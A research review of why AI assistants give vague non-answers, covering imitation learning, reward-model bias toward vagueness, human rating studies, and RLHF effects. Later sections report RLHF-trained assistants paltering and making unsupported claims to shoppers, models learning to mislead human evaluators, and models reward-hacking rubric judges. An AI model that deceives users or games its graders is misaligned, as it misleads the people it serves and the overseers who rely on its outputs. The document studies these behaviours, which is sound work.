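Khayrallah and Sedoc devised a test, called Relative Utterance Quantity, to measure what a chatbot has learned regardless of how software picks its replies. For each exchange in the training data, the test checks whether the model gives a higher score to the real reply or to "I don't know". It averages scores per token, so a short reply has no automatic advantage. The real reply should score higher, since the model was trained on it.

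Researchers trained a chatbot on about 80,000 turns of everyday dialogue for learners of English, and "I don't know" scored higher than the real reply in 71.5% of cases. Removing the most generic exchanges before training reduced this only to 62.1%. The researchers then tried many combinations of training settings on the original data, and the best one reduced it to less than 5%.

This result is evidence against imitation itself being the cause. Both chatbots learned to predict the same text, but the first strongly preferred the stock reply and the best one almost never did. The biggest difference in their training was dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training to discourage memorising. The first used a rate of 0.4 and the best one used none. The first had probably not learned the particular replies well enough to prefer them, so the stock reply remained the safest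 prediction.

But the better chatbot may mostly have memorised its training examples. On prompts it had never seen, "I don't know" still won 64.3% of the time, down from 87.8%. People also saw little difference between the two chatbots. On a five-point scale, the average rating rose from 3.5 to 3.8 for coherence and from 2.6 to 2.7 for interest, and in direct comparisons people preferred each chatbot about 36% of the time.

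A model isn't always at fault, however, when it gives "I don't know" a higher probability than a specific answer to a new prompt. In the airliner example, a model that perfectly predicted how people reply would give the stock reply a probability of 25% and each specific wording 1.5%. It would fail the test every time, but ordinary sampling would still produce a specific answer three times out of four.

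These chatbots were trained from scratch on short exchanges, and their typical stock reply was an abstention. Their failures show how predicting text can lead to empty replies, but they aren't evidence of how often current base models, which learn from far more text, produce them.

### Learning the style of an answer without its content

The example answers developers use to fine-tune a model often come from a person or model that knows more. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) studied what a weaker model learns from such answers. They fine-tuned open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on tens of thousands of ChatGPT answers from public sources. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the fine-tuned models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

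Tests of knowledge gave a very different picture. The figures below are for LLaMA models, with the 13-billion-parameter version in the last row.

| Measure | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in an authoritative tone | 57% | 98% | 98% |
| Uses a list where ChatGPT did | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Factual questions answered correctly | 20% | 15% | 31% |

In the ChatGPT column, the figures for tone and lists show how closely a second set of ChatGPT's answers matches the first. The fine-tuned model almost matched ChatGPT's style but got worse at the facts. The same model did better with narrow training, getting 27% right when the researchers used only about 6,000 short factual questions with ChatGPT's answers. They suggest that fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to bring out knowledge it already has.

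The failures in this study were mostly hallucinations. When asked how one family of learning algorithms improves on another, the fine-tuned model copied ChatGPT's layout (an overview, a list of differences and a summary) but filled it with false claims. Because ChatGPT's style is detailed, the imitation contained invented details. A model would probably have copied a vague style just as readily, but the study didn't test this.

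Later work explains how it could happen. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, call a question unfamiliar if the model did badly on it before fine-tuning. With such a question, the model has little to connect the question to its answer. It can still reduce its loss by learning what answers to unfamiliar questions tend to look like. They call the result an intelligent "blind guess":

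P_unf = the P that minimises Σ L(P, sᵢ), summed over the unfamiliar examples

Here sᵢ is the example answer to question i, L is the loss, and P is a single set of probabilities that the model uses for every unfamiliar question.

In one experiment, a model was fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions with the options A to D. The correct answers were spread evenly across the four letters for familiar questions, but were always B or C for unfamiliar ones. On new questions, the model favoured the correct letter when the subject was familiar. As the questions became less familiar, its predictions approached an even split between B and C.

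In another experiment, with short factual questions, the researchers replaced the answers to unfamiliar questions with "I don't know". The model then said "I don't know" more often as new questions became less familiar. When the researchers assigned the same number of "I don't know" labels at random, the model gave that reply at about the same rate on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

If the example answers are specific on well-known subjects and vague on obscure ones, perhaps because the writers were also unsure, a model could learn by the same process to say "a range of factors" whenever it doesn't know the cause. Nobody appears to have tested this with vague explanations, but it is the most direct route from imitation to plausible non-answers that the evidence suggests. A possible fix is for developers to find the questions a model can't answer and change their example answers before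 fine-tuning.

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) reports a test of that fix. When the training data included facts the model lacked, its accuracy on new questions fell from 43.0% to 38.8% as training went on. After the researchers changed the training answers for those facts to "I don't know", the model attempted only 56 to 59% of the questions, but it got 61.8% of those right regardless of how long they trained it.

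This can't explain non-answers when the model could have given the cause. *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (2026) compared base models with versions tuned to follow instructions. In one model family, the base model recalled more facts in every category, even when the tuned version had a detailed prompt, worked examples and follow-up questions. Facts that the base model could supply had become very rare in the tuned model's output. The comparison covers facts, not explanations. It also doesn't show whether imitation or preference training reduced recall, because tuning often includes both.

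The 2023 result on copying stronger models now needs qualifying. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) reports that developers routinely train smaller models on the written reasoning of stronger ones, and that this can reproduce a substantial part of the stronger models' capability. Many of its examples come from mathematics, where the text shows the steps as well as the result. A finished answer such as "costly and complex" has no steps to learn from. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) cites evidence that copying even a stronger model's surface style significantly affects what the copy can do, so style and content may be harder to separate than the earlier study implied.

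Habits can also spread through answers that contain no mistakes. *Imprinting* (2026) describes an experiment in which teacher models with contrasting attitudes to safety and pragmatism completed the same tasks. The researchers trained student models from other families only on the correct answers, and the students' behaviour could still shift towards their teacher's. If vagueness spreads in the same way, checking example answers for errors won't prevent it.

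### The experiment that would settle it

One experiment could test all three explanations on current models. People, a base model and the assistant built from it would answer the same why-questions, and annotators would label the answers without knowing their source. Adding a version of the model fine-tuned only on example answers would separate the effects of imitation from those of training on preferences.

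| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| At temperature 1, the base model gives about as many non-answers as people do | The model copies people's rate |
| The base model gives more of them as the temperature falls | Choosing likely text inflates the rate |
| The fine-tuned model's non-answers cluster on questions whose cause it can't pick from a list | The model has learned the style without the knowledge |
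| The rate rises only in the finished assistant | Something after imitation is responsible |

The human answers should be a random sample, not the top-voted ones, since a base model learns from lower-voted answers too. Headings and lists would have to be removed from all the answers, or coders would quickly recognise the assistant's. The sample also needs to be fairly large. If the true rates were 10% and 15%, comparing 200 answers from each source could easily miss the difference, while comparing 1,000 from each would almost certainly detect it.

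Getting a fair answer from the base model is the hardest part. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) compared the properties that people, base models and tuned models list for abstract concepts. With one example in the prompt, more than half of the base models' outputs were unusable, so the researchers used three examples. But when the two added examples emphasised one type of property, the base models' output shifted towards that type by 6 to 8 percentage points, about twice as much as the tuned models' did. Similarly, a prompt full of good explanations would make a base model look better at explaining than it is. It would be safer to use several sets of examples, with different shares of non-answers, and see how much the results change.

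The training data of recent base models also includes a great deal of text generated by other models. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) describes OpenAI's davinci-002 as the last model in its comparison not trained on such text. A newer base model that gave many non-answers might have learned them from assistants rather than from people. Including an older base model would help check this.

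No published study appears to have run the full experiment, although several have run parts of it. The benchmark of stylistic variation compares human writing with text from base and tuned models, and a base version of LLaMA 3.1 came closest to human writing overall. But the benchmark measures only style, not whether a text answers a question.

Srikanth, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *No Questions are Stupid, but some are Poorly Posed*, compared how people and 12 assistants answered the same questions from another Reddit forum. They listed each question's possible meanings and checked which ones each answer addressed. On average, a person's answer covered 44% of the meanings and an assistant's covered 77%, even though the assistants were limited to five sentences. When asked "Why can't I get drunk?", most people took the question to be about how the asker was drinking, while the assistants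 brought up the legal drinking age and medicines that interact with alcohol.

An answer that tries to cover every meaning in five sentences has little room to explain any of them, but the study didn't assess whether the answers were correct or whether they gave a cause. It also included no base models, so it can't show where the assistants learned to answer so broadly. Srikanth and colleagues suggest that this breadth may come from training on what satisfies people.

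## Do human raters and reward models prefer non-answers?

Preference training can teach an assistant to give non-answers only if it scores them above real answers. The error could come from the people who compare responses or from the reward model trained on their choices. Psychologists have tested how people react to dodged questions and empty explanations, and recent studies have tested whether reward models favor vague responses.

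### How people miss a dodged question

Rogers and Norton (2011), in *The Artful Dodger*, played people a mock political debate. The second speaker's answer, about universal health care, was the same for everyone, but some participants heard it after a question about health care and others after a question about illegal drugs. Afterwards, participants tried to pick the question the speaker had been asked from four options, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

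| Study | What varied | Picked the right question when he answered it | Picked the right question when he dodged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (333 people) | No instructions | 88% | 39% |
| 1 | Told to notice whether they liked the speakers | 78% | 25% |
| 1 | Told to notice whether the speakers answered | about 89% | 69% |
| 2 (243 people) | Dodged a question about drugs | 82% | 54% |
| 2 | Dodged a question about the War on Terror | 82% | 70% |
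| 3 (275 people) | Dodged a question about drugs | 84% | 67% |
| 4 (288 people) | Question not on screen during the answer | 85% | 39% |
| 4 | Question on screen during the answer | 95% | 88% |

The 89% follows from the paper's other figures. The mismatch was easy to see in writing, since 94% of a separate group who read the answer by itself matched it to health care. Rogers and Norton think listeners miss it because they are focused on deciding whether they like the speaker. The first study supports this. Asking people to think about whether they liked the speaker made little difference, which suggests they were already doing so, while asking them to check whether the speaker answered the question helped a lot.

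Dodging the drug question did not measurably lower the speaker's ratings. On a six-point scale combining trust, liking, honesty and capability, he averaged 3.28 when he dodged it and 3.46 when he answered the question he was given, a difference that could be due to chance. He averaged 2.75 when he dodged the terrorism question. In the third study, he averaged 2.78 when he answered the right question but stumbled over his words, and 3.24 when he dodged fluently. This is worrying for anyone who collects ratings of AI assistants, because their non-answers are almost always fluent.

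Keeping the question on screen more than doubled the share of people who remembered it after a dodge. But the fourth study measured only memory, and remembering the question may not be enough to make listeners rate the speaker lower. In the second study, listeners who correctly recalled the drug question rated the speaker no lower than those who didn't. Listeners who remembered the question rated him lower only when it was about terrorism.

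People who rate an assistant's responses can usually see the question and reread the text, so they should notice dodges more easily than people watching a debate. But their task may also be harder, because the dodges can be closer to the question. The health-care answer addresses a different question, while "costly and technically complex" is still about airliner speeds. If closer dodges are harder to notice, this one should be very hard to notice.

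### Why empty explanations satisfy people

Another set of experiments comes closer to plausible non-answers, because the bad explanations only restate the fact they are supposed to explain. One item concerns the "curse of knowledge": people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation is that people have trouble taking someone else's point of view. The bad one is that people make more mistakes when judging what others know, which just restates the finding. Some participants also read that brain scans point to frontal-lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge, which sounds scientific but adds nothing to either explanation.

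*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) describes the original 2008 study, which tested 81 novices, 22 neuroscience students and 48 experts. All three groups rated good explanations higher than bad ones. Adding irrelevant neuroscience raised novices' and students' ratings of bad explanations, but not experts' ratings.

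Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, ran a version that closely resembles preference labelling. They showed 130 undergraduates and 130 online workers a good and a bad explanation side by side, with the description of the phenomenon still visible above them. Participants chose the more satisfying explanation or said the two were equal.

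| Which explanation contained neuroscience | Trials on which people chose the good explanation |
|---|---|
| Both | 72.0% |
| Neither | 63.5% |
| Only the bad one | 51.7% |

Even when the explanations contained no neuroscience, people failed to choose the real one on more than a third of trials. Some of those trials were ties, and in one of the four items the two versions differed by only a few words. The drop from 63.5% to 51.7% came mainly from the undergraduates. Among the online workers, who are probably more like the people who label data for AI developers, that difference could have been due to chance.

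People also rated longer explanations higher. In another experiment, 381 people rated single explanations from −3 to +3. Good explanations averaged 0.58, and bad ones, which were restatements, averaged −0.13. Adding words and adding neuroscience each raised the average by about 0.2, nearly a third of the difference between good and bad explanations.

A name can have a similar effect. Giffin, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2017), in *The explanatory effect of a label*, told people about Randy, who took an expensive painting from his office after a colleague jokingly suggested it. The explanation was that Randy had a tendency to imitate others and obey commands. Across this and three similar stories, people rated such explanations 3.40 out of 7 on average. When the explanation also called the tendency "Depathapy", a word invented for the study, the average was 4.40.

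The gap shrank to 0.34 in a later experiment where both versions stated that the condition caused the behaviour. Giffin and colleagues conclude that people take a name as a sign that some cause exists. That is often reasonable, as when a doctor names a disease, but the name doesn't identify the cause. Hemmatian and Sloman, in *Explaining without Information*, found that familiar labels made explanations seem better even when the labels only renamed what was being explained. An assistant could give such an explanation by saying that airliners stopped getting faster because of "the cruise-speed plateau".

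The evidence for these findings is mixed. Väth and colleagues had 430 people online rate explanations of 18 phenomena, again from −3 to +3. Neuroscience raised ratings mainly among people with less expertise. The researchers also ran a classroom version with 887 students between 2008 and 2022, using only the curse-of-knowledge item. In that version, the irrelevant sentence lowered the good explanation's average rating from 0.83 to 0.28, on a scale from −2 to +2, and made little difference to the bad one's. Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?*, failed three times to reproduce a related effect, in which irrelevant chemistry, for example, makes a biology explanation more satisfying. They suggest that such effects may be weaker than researchers thought, or may be changing over time. Väth and colleagues cite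 a meta-analysis of 60 experiments that found a mild effect of neuroscience on laypeople.

The small gap between ratings of good and bad explanations is a more consistent finding. In the online study, good explanations averaged 0.89 and restatements 0.20. Expertise didn't reliably widen the gap, and some researchers with years of neuroscience experience gave restatements a 2 or a 3. An earlier study that Väth and colleagues cite found a much wider gap among experts (1.53 versus −0.66), so it's unclear whether expertise helps people tell good explanations from bad ones.

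The people in these studies were unreliable judges, but on average they still preferred real explanations to empty ones. A reward model can learn the right preference from unreliable judges if it has enough comparisons, but the preference will be weak. By the Bradley–Terry formula, choosing the good explanation 63.5% of the time corresponds to a score gap of about 0.55, even with every tie counted as a vote for the bad one. At 51.7%, the gap is only about 0.07, which a small bonus for length or confident wording could outweigh.

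### What this means for the rating screen

None of these studies used responses from AI assistants, but they suggest how to lay out the screen where raters compare such responses. The full question should stay next to the responses, in the user's own words. Rogers and Norton warn that a vague on-screen summary, such as "the economy", could make it easier to dodge the question. Shortening the airliner question to "airliner speeds" would similarly make facts about Concorde look like an answer.

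Before choosing the better response, raters could highlight the sentence in each one that gives the cause, or tick a box if there isn't one. This would require them to check for an answer. In the first debate study, telling people to check raised their recall after a dodge from 39% to 69%. After raters choose, the screen could show a reference answer, for those who don't know the cause, and let them revise their choice.

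The screen also needs an option for raters to mark that neither response answers the question. Raters who have to choose between two non-answers will probably choose the one that reads better, and the reward model will learn from that choice. A separate score for writing quality would let raters credit fluent prose without treating it as an explanation.

A developer can test such a screen before paying for it at scale. Half the raters would use the old screen and half the new one, on pairs in which only one response contains the cause. If raters chose that response 64% of the time with the old screen and 75% with the new one, about 250 independent comparisons per screen would usually be enough to detect the improvement. The extra steps take time, so it makes sense to use them only for why-questions.

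### Testing a reward model by rewriting

To test whether a reward model gives responses higher scores for being vague, it is better to change only how vague a response is than to collect vague and specific responses and compare their average scores. Vague responses may also be longer, tidier or more polite, and comparing averages would mix up all these effects.

A language model can do the rewriting, but it tends to change other things too. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever it was told to change. The paper's solution is to rewrite each response twice. To test vagueness, the first rewrite makes a specific answer vague, and the second makes that vague version specific again. The test then compares the two rewrites and ignores the original.

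In this invented example, the reward model takes off 0.5 for typos and adds 0.2 for vagueness:

| Version of the answer | Vague? | Typos? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | Yes | 1.0 |
| First rewrite | Yes | No | 1.7 |
| Second rewrite | No | No | 1.5 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that vagueness is worth 0.7. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct 0.2, because neither has typos. For answers that start out specific, the estimate is the average over all questions of

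R(x, Re(y, vague)) − R(x, Re(Re(y, vague), specific))

where x is the question, y is the original answer, R is the reward model's score and Re(y, vague) is the rewriter's output when told to make y vague. For answers that start out vague, the two rewrites happen in the opposite order.

Reber and colleagues prove that this gives the right answer on average, assuming that the rewriter's side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and that they change the score by the same amount whether or not the response is vague.

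The first assumption is less likely to hold for vagueness. A rewriter can make an answer vague by deleting facts, but it has to supply facts to make the answer specific again. For the airliner question, it might restore the explanation about shock waves or invent one about a treaty. If the reward model then gave the answer a lower score because of the invented treaty, the test would wrongly count this as a preference for vagueness. Someone therefore has to check that the second rewrite is true and gives the same cause as the original.

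### Skew and miscalibration

Bharadwaj and colleagues used double rewriting in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* to test five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They report two measures. For vagueness, skew is the share of pairs in which the model gives the vague version the higher score, and miscalibration is the share in which the model and the majority of human judges disagree:

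Skew = (1/N) Σ 1(Δsᵢ > 0)

Miscalibration = (1/N) Σ |1(Δsᵢ > 0) − 1(people prefer the vague version of pair i)|

N is the number of pairs, and Δsᵢ is the score of the vague version in pair i minus the score of the specific one. 1(…) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a developer tests ten pairs:

| Pairs | People prefer | Model prefers | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
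| 1 and 2 | Vague | Vague | 0 |
| 3 to 6 | Specific | Vague | 4 |
| 7 | Vague | Specific | 1 |
| 8 to 10 | Specific | Specific | 0 |

The model scores the vague version higher in six of the ten pairs, so its skew is 60%. People prefer the vague version in three, so their skew is 30%. The model's ranking differs from people's in five pairs, so miscalibration is 50%.

A model with the right skew can still be wrong about individual pairs. If the model had scored the vague version higher only in pairs 8 to 10, its skew would have matched people's 30%, but it would have disagreed with them on six pairs. Neither measure accounts for the size of the score difference. A model that scores vague versions 0.01 higher has the same skew as one that scores them 3 higher, although the second gives an assistant a much stronger incentive to be vague.

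### What the models preferred

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the same public dataset of human preferences. They also tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as LLM judges. Their test of vagueness used 100 questions about natural language processing research. People wrote 78 of them, and the researchers generated the other 22.

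On average, the reward models preferred the vague version in about 61% of pairs and disagreed with the human majority in more than half, which is more often than a coin toss would. The LLM judges also preferred vague versions more often than people did, and vagueness was one of the two features on which they differed most from people. Reward models preferred the more structured version in 89.5% of pairs, but people usually did too, so the models disagreed with the human majority in only about 15%.

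Bharadwaj and colleagues also measured the correlation between each feature and preferences, on a scale from −1 to 1. Averaged over all five features, the correlation was −0.12 for people and 0.36 for a reward model. So people slightly disliked responses with more of these features, while the reward model had a moderate tendency to score them higher. These averages don't show how strongly vagueness alone correlated with preferences.

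The reward models may have learned to favor lists and jargon consistently from weaker preferences in their training data. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from that data, raters picked the response with a list 65.5% of the time when only one response had one, and the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one used it. The models' preference for vagueness is harder to explain this way, because vagueness had about the same correlation with the training raters' choices as with people's choices in the experiment, where people mostly preferred the specific version.

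Reward models may score vague responses higher because of other features those responses share. In the paper's published example, the question is how researchers have studied generating clarifying questions. The specific response discusses particular models and methods in prose. The vague one has headings such as "Data Utilization" and "Diverse Applications" with little under each. A reward model that scores lists higher could choose the vague response for its layout. The instruction for the vagueness rewrites didn't tell the rewriter to keep the format the same, so this test can't separate the effect of vagueness from the effect of format.

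### How much weight the result can bear

The human data are weaker for vagueness than for the other features. For length, structure, jargon and sycophancy, Bharadwaj and colleagues recruited 300 online participants per feature and collected three judgements on each pair. The vagueness questions often needed specialist knowledge, so three of the researchers judged those pairs. They knew the study's purpose and could probably recognise a response that had been made vague on purpose.

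The experts agreed with one another more than the online participants did. Their agreement rate was 85.7%, counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3, so about 57% of their votes were unanimous. Three people choosing at random between two responses would be unanimous 25% of the time and would score 75%. The experts' majority verdicts are therefore informative, but about 43% of them were decided by a single vote.

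The reward models rated vague responses more favourably than three specialists did, but ordinary raters might have rated them just as favourably. Someone who doesn't know the field might find a broad overview reassuring, much as many participants in the neuroscience experiments accepted a restatement. But the training data provides some evidence against this, since its raters don't appear to have favoured vagueness either. On balance, the problem seems more likely to lie in what the reward models learned than in what people wanted. Repeating the vagueness test with ordinary raters would be a cheap way to check.

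The sample was also small. With 100 pairs, a single model's skew of 61% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, so the true value could be near 50%. The disagreement with the specialists is stronger evidence than the skew.

A larger gap is that the pairs compare breadth with depth, not responses that omit the cause with responses that give it. The rewriter had to mention many aspects of the topic without explaining any in depth for the vague version, and go deeper into the most relevant one for the specific version. A broad response to the airliner question could list drag near the speed of sound among five factors and so give part of the cause, while a deep response could discuss Concorde's ticket prices for three paragraphs without giving any of it.

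To test how a reward model scores answers that omit the cause, a developer could take why-questions with known answers and rewrite each answer twice. The first rewrite would replace the cause with true, related statements, and the second would restore it. The two rewrites would need to match in length, layout and confidence. If the model then scored the first one higher, it would be favoring a non-answer.

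### Newer reward models and judges

Nobody appears to have repeated the vagueness test on the reward models of 2026, but studies of related features give some idea of what to expect. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, most of them close to the best available, and put a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" in front of some answers. All five models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged. When the hedge came before the correct answer, the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

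This penalty could favour plausible non-answers over honest uncertainty. "Flying faster would be costly and technically complex" would avoid it because it contains no hedge, while "I'm not entirely sure, but I think drag rises steeply near the speed of sound" would be penalised even though it gives the cause. Fein and colleagues didn't test this comparison, because they used questions with definite right and wrong answers.

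They also found that developers can overcorrect. The oldest of the five models favoured long answers. The developers of several newer models had tried to remove that preference, and those models penalised long answers instead. When the correct solution to a school mathematics problem was long, they were more likely to choose a shorter wrong one. The same penalty might favour a short non-answer over a full explanation that needs several sentences.

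Other work suggests that judges can favour detail. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes "concreteness" among the 12 biases in its benchmark, meaning a preference for numbers and technical terms whether or not they improve the answer. *BiasScope* (2026) lists a similar "specificity bias", along with an opposite tendency to prefer simple explanations to more complete ones. The same judge might prefer a sweeping overview of a research field in one case, and in another prefer an invented treaty with a date to a correct but plain account of drag. Developers should therefore test for a preference for vagueness as well as a preference for detail, since fixing one could make the other worse.

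Zhou and colleagues also distinguish judgement errors from biases, which matters for fixing the problem. A judge makes a judgement error when it misreads the quality of a response because it lacks knowledge or reasons badly, and it shows a bias when something irrelevant, such as tone or layout, systematically changes its verdict. A reward model that prefers "costly and complex" might fail to detect that the cause is missing, which is a judgement error, or it might detect this but give more credit for smooth wording, which is a bias.

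A developer can test whether an LLM judge missed the omission or is biased toward non-answers by adding the known cause to the judge's instructions and running the same pairs again. If the judge then switches to the response that contains the cause, it probably missed the omission, and reference answers should help. If it still prefers the non-answer, the problem is more likely a bias, and the judge will need different training, for example on pairs in which the non-answer loses.

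## What answers become when a model is trained on those preferences

A reward model that scores non-answers too highly does no harm until a developer trains an assistant on its scores. Even then, non-answers may not become more common, so the best evidence comes from comparing the same model before and after training.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training strengthens a habit. The habit they study is agreeing with whatever the user seems to believe. It grows at first if the responses that show it score higher, on average, than the model's other responses. For non-answers, the same condition would be:

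initial change in the share of non-answers ∝ p(1 − p) × (average score of non-answers − average score of other responses)

Suppose 10% of a model's responses are non-answers before training, and every non-answer scores 2.0 while every other response scores 1.2. With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, ideal training would multiply each response's probability by e^(β × score), then rescale so the probabilities sum to 1. β is larger when the penalty is weaker. The share of non-answers would rise to 20% with β = 1 and to 86% with β = 5. If the scores were swapped, β = 5 would cut the share to 0.2%.

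Training's effect on non-answers depends on the average rewards of responses the model actually writes, so a test on matched pairs can't show whether non-answers will become more common. A reward model may score the vague version higher when everything else is equal. But if the assistant's specific responses also tend to be better organised, and the reward model scores that higher too, training could still make non-answers rarer.

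The formula also implies that training can't strengthen a habit the model doesn't have. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted biases in a judge by adding a bonus of 0.5 for a feature such as certain words, a set format or self-praise. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model in eight such set-ups, and it learned to exploit the bias in six. The researchers suspect that in the other two the rewarded feature was too rare for the model to discover. On one dataset, the model took about 116 steps to exploit a preference for certain words and 478 to exploit one for self-praise. Non-answers are probably common enough in ordinary writing for a model to produce some from the start.

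### Training for satisfaction

Liang and colleagues tested two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, before and after RLHF. The trained versions came from *RLHS* (2025), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers. There, evaluators' satisfaction with a shopping assistant rose steadily during training, while the real benefit to shoppers fell below zero. When the ratings accounted for how a purchase would turn out, the benefit rose instead.

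The before-and-after comparison used three benchmarks. In Marketplace, the assistant has a table of product features, but the shopper sees only prices and asks which product has a feature they need. BullshitEval has 2,400 scenarios in which the assistant plays one of 100 roles, such as a financial adviser or a car salesperson. Political Neutrality covers political opinions, human rights and conspiracy theories. An LLM judge marked whether each response contained each form of bullshit. The increases below are probably percentage points, since the paper's charts show shares of responses.

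| Form | Marketplace | BullshitEval | Political Neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | +39.8 | +9.4 | +6.1 |
| Weasel words | +26.8 | +9.9 | +9.8 |
| Paltering | +57.8 | +7.9 | +4.1 |
| Unverified claims | +55.6 | +9.4 | +4.2 |

The large increases were on the benchmark closest to the training. On the other two, which better show whether the habit spreads to new subjects, the increases were 4 to 10 points. The figures for weasel words also depend on a judge's decisions in a category where human raters barely agreed with one another.

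None of these figures measures how often an answer leaves out a cause, because the shoppers ask whether a product has a feature and none of BullshitEval's six question types is about causes. But some of the responses after training closely resemble plausible non-answers. One shopper needed a television with an OLED screen. Before RLHF, the assistant said that the panel type wasn't specified for two of the televisions and that the third had an LED panel. After RLHF, it said that the first two "could potentially deliver superior picture quality with deeper blacks". This is on topic and sounds helpful, but it no longer tells the shopper that the assistant doesn't know whether either television has an OLED screen.

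Another result from the same study points away from vagueness. Liang and colleagues also classified what the assistant claimed about the requested feature. These are the results for the larger model, before and after RLHF:

| What the assistant's table showed | Claimed the product had the feature | Said it was unspecified or uncertain | Claimed the product lacked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% → 97.8% | 8.8% → 1.0% | 3.7% → 1.2% |
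| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% | 16.8% → 5.8% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% → 67.9% | 26.3% → 6.3% | 61.9% → 25.8% |

When the table didn't mention the feature, expressions of uncertainty almost disappeared, and unsupported claims that the product had it became four times as common. The smaller model changed similarly, with expressions of uncertainty falling from 61.7% to 10.9%. Training for satisfaction can therefore replace "I don't know" with a confident claim as well as with vague wording. A single response can do both, because a phrase like "deeper blacks" suggests the answer the shopper wants without stating it.

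The trained models still seem to have the correct information. The researchers asked them separately whether each product had the feature, then compared the probability they assigned to "yes" with what they had told the shopper. The Bullshit Index, which rises as claims and probabilities become less closely related, increased by 0.285 on a scale from 0 to 1. An increase is expected when a model has information but doesn't state it.

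Paltering hurt shoppers more than vague wording did. In a statistical model that separated the four forms, the harm associated with paltering nearly doubled after RLHF, from 0.49 to 0.89 on the study's scale of benefit. For example, an assistant recommended the cheapest vacuum cleaner as one that "may meet your requirement" for a HEPA filter, and praised its price and popularity, but left out that its filter type was unspecified. Weasel words did slight harm before RLHF and no measurable harm afterwards. Empty rhetoric had no measurable effect on the quality of the shopper's choice before or after RLHF.

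If the same thing happened with why-questions, an assistant that didn't know why airliners had stopped getting faster might stop admitting it. It could reply that flying faster is costly and complex, or it could blame an invented 1974 treaty. A developer who counted only non-answers would miss the replies that gave a false reason.

### Approval without correctness

Researchers had already seen that the answers people approve of are not always correct. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained two 7-billion-parameter models, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs. People then had three minutes to check an answer against its passage, or ten minutes to check a program.

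| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model trained on general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Passages, reward model trained on judgements of similar answers | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, passing the two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the later outputs were more convincing without being more correct. Reviewers spent about as long on the trained models' outputs as on the earlier ones, so they weren't being lazier. Training that rewarded correctness itself made the model more accurate, and its errors misled people far less often.

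This is evidence about persuasion rather than non-answers, because the passage model always had to choose between two options and argue for its choice. After training, it defended wrong choices with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. Giving a specific but false cause would be closer to that behaviour than answering "costly and complex".

### Training on rubrics

Rubrics could in principle prevent this, because a criterion can name the cause that an answer must give. But the criterion only helps if the judge checks that the answer gives that cause.

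In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how often a judge credits a response for something it doesn't contain. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 training steps, the judge and a panel of three more capable models graded the model's responses to the same 300 test questions in each subject. The panel played no part in the training.

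The researchers then looked only at criteria that the judge had just begun to credit, and asked what share of that credit was wrong:

Exploitation rate = Σ w N J / Σ w N

For each criterion, w is its weight. N is 1 if the training judge credits it now but didn't at the previous check, and 0 otherwise. J is 1 if all three panel members reject it.

Suppose an assistant's answer to the airliner question changes from a remark about Concorde to "Economic and aerodynamic factors make faster flight unattractive." The judge now credits two more criteria, one for mentioning cost (3 points) and one for explaining that drag rises steeply near the speed of sound (5 points). The panel accepts the first, but all three members reject the second. The exploitation rate is 5 / (3 + 5), or 62.5%.

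| Subject | Training judge | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Weak | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | Weak | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | Strong | 92.1% | 15 to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Strong | 92.1% | 19 to 28%, no upward trend |

Most of the apparent progress late in training with the weak judge was false. At the start, the weak judge had agreed with the panel on about four criteria in five, but training favours whatever the judge credits, so the judge's errors make up a growing share of what the model learns. The true rates of wrong credits may be higher, because a credit counts as wrong only when all three panel members reject it. The panel members also make errors, with macro-F1 scores of about 80% against medical and scientific experts.

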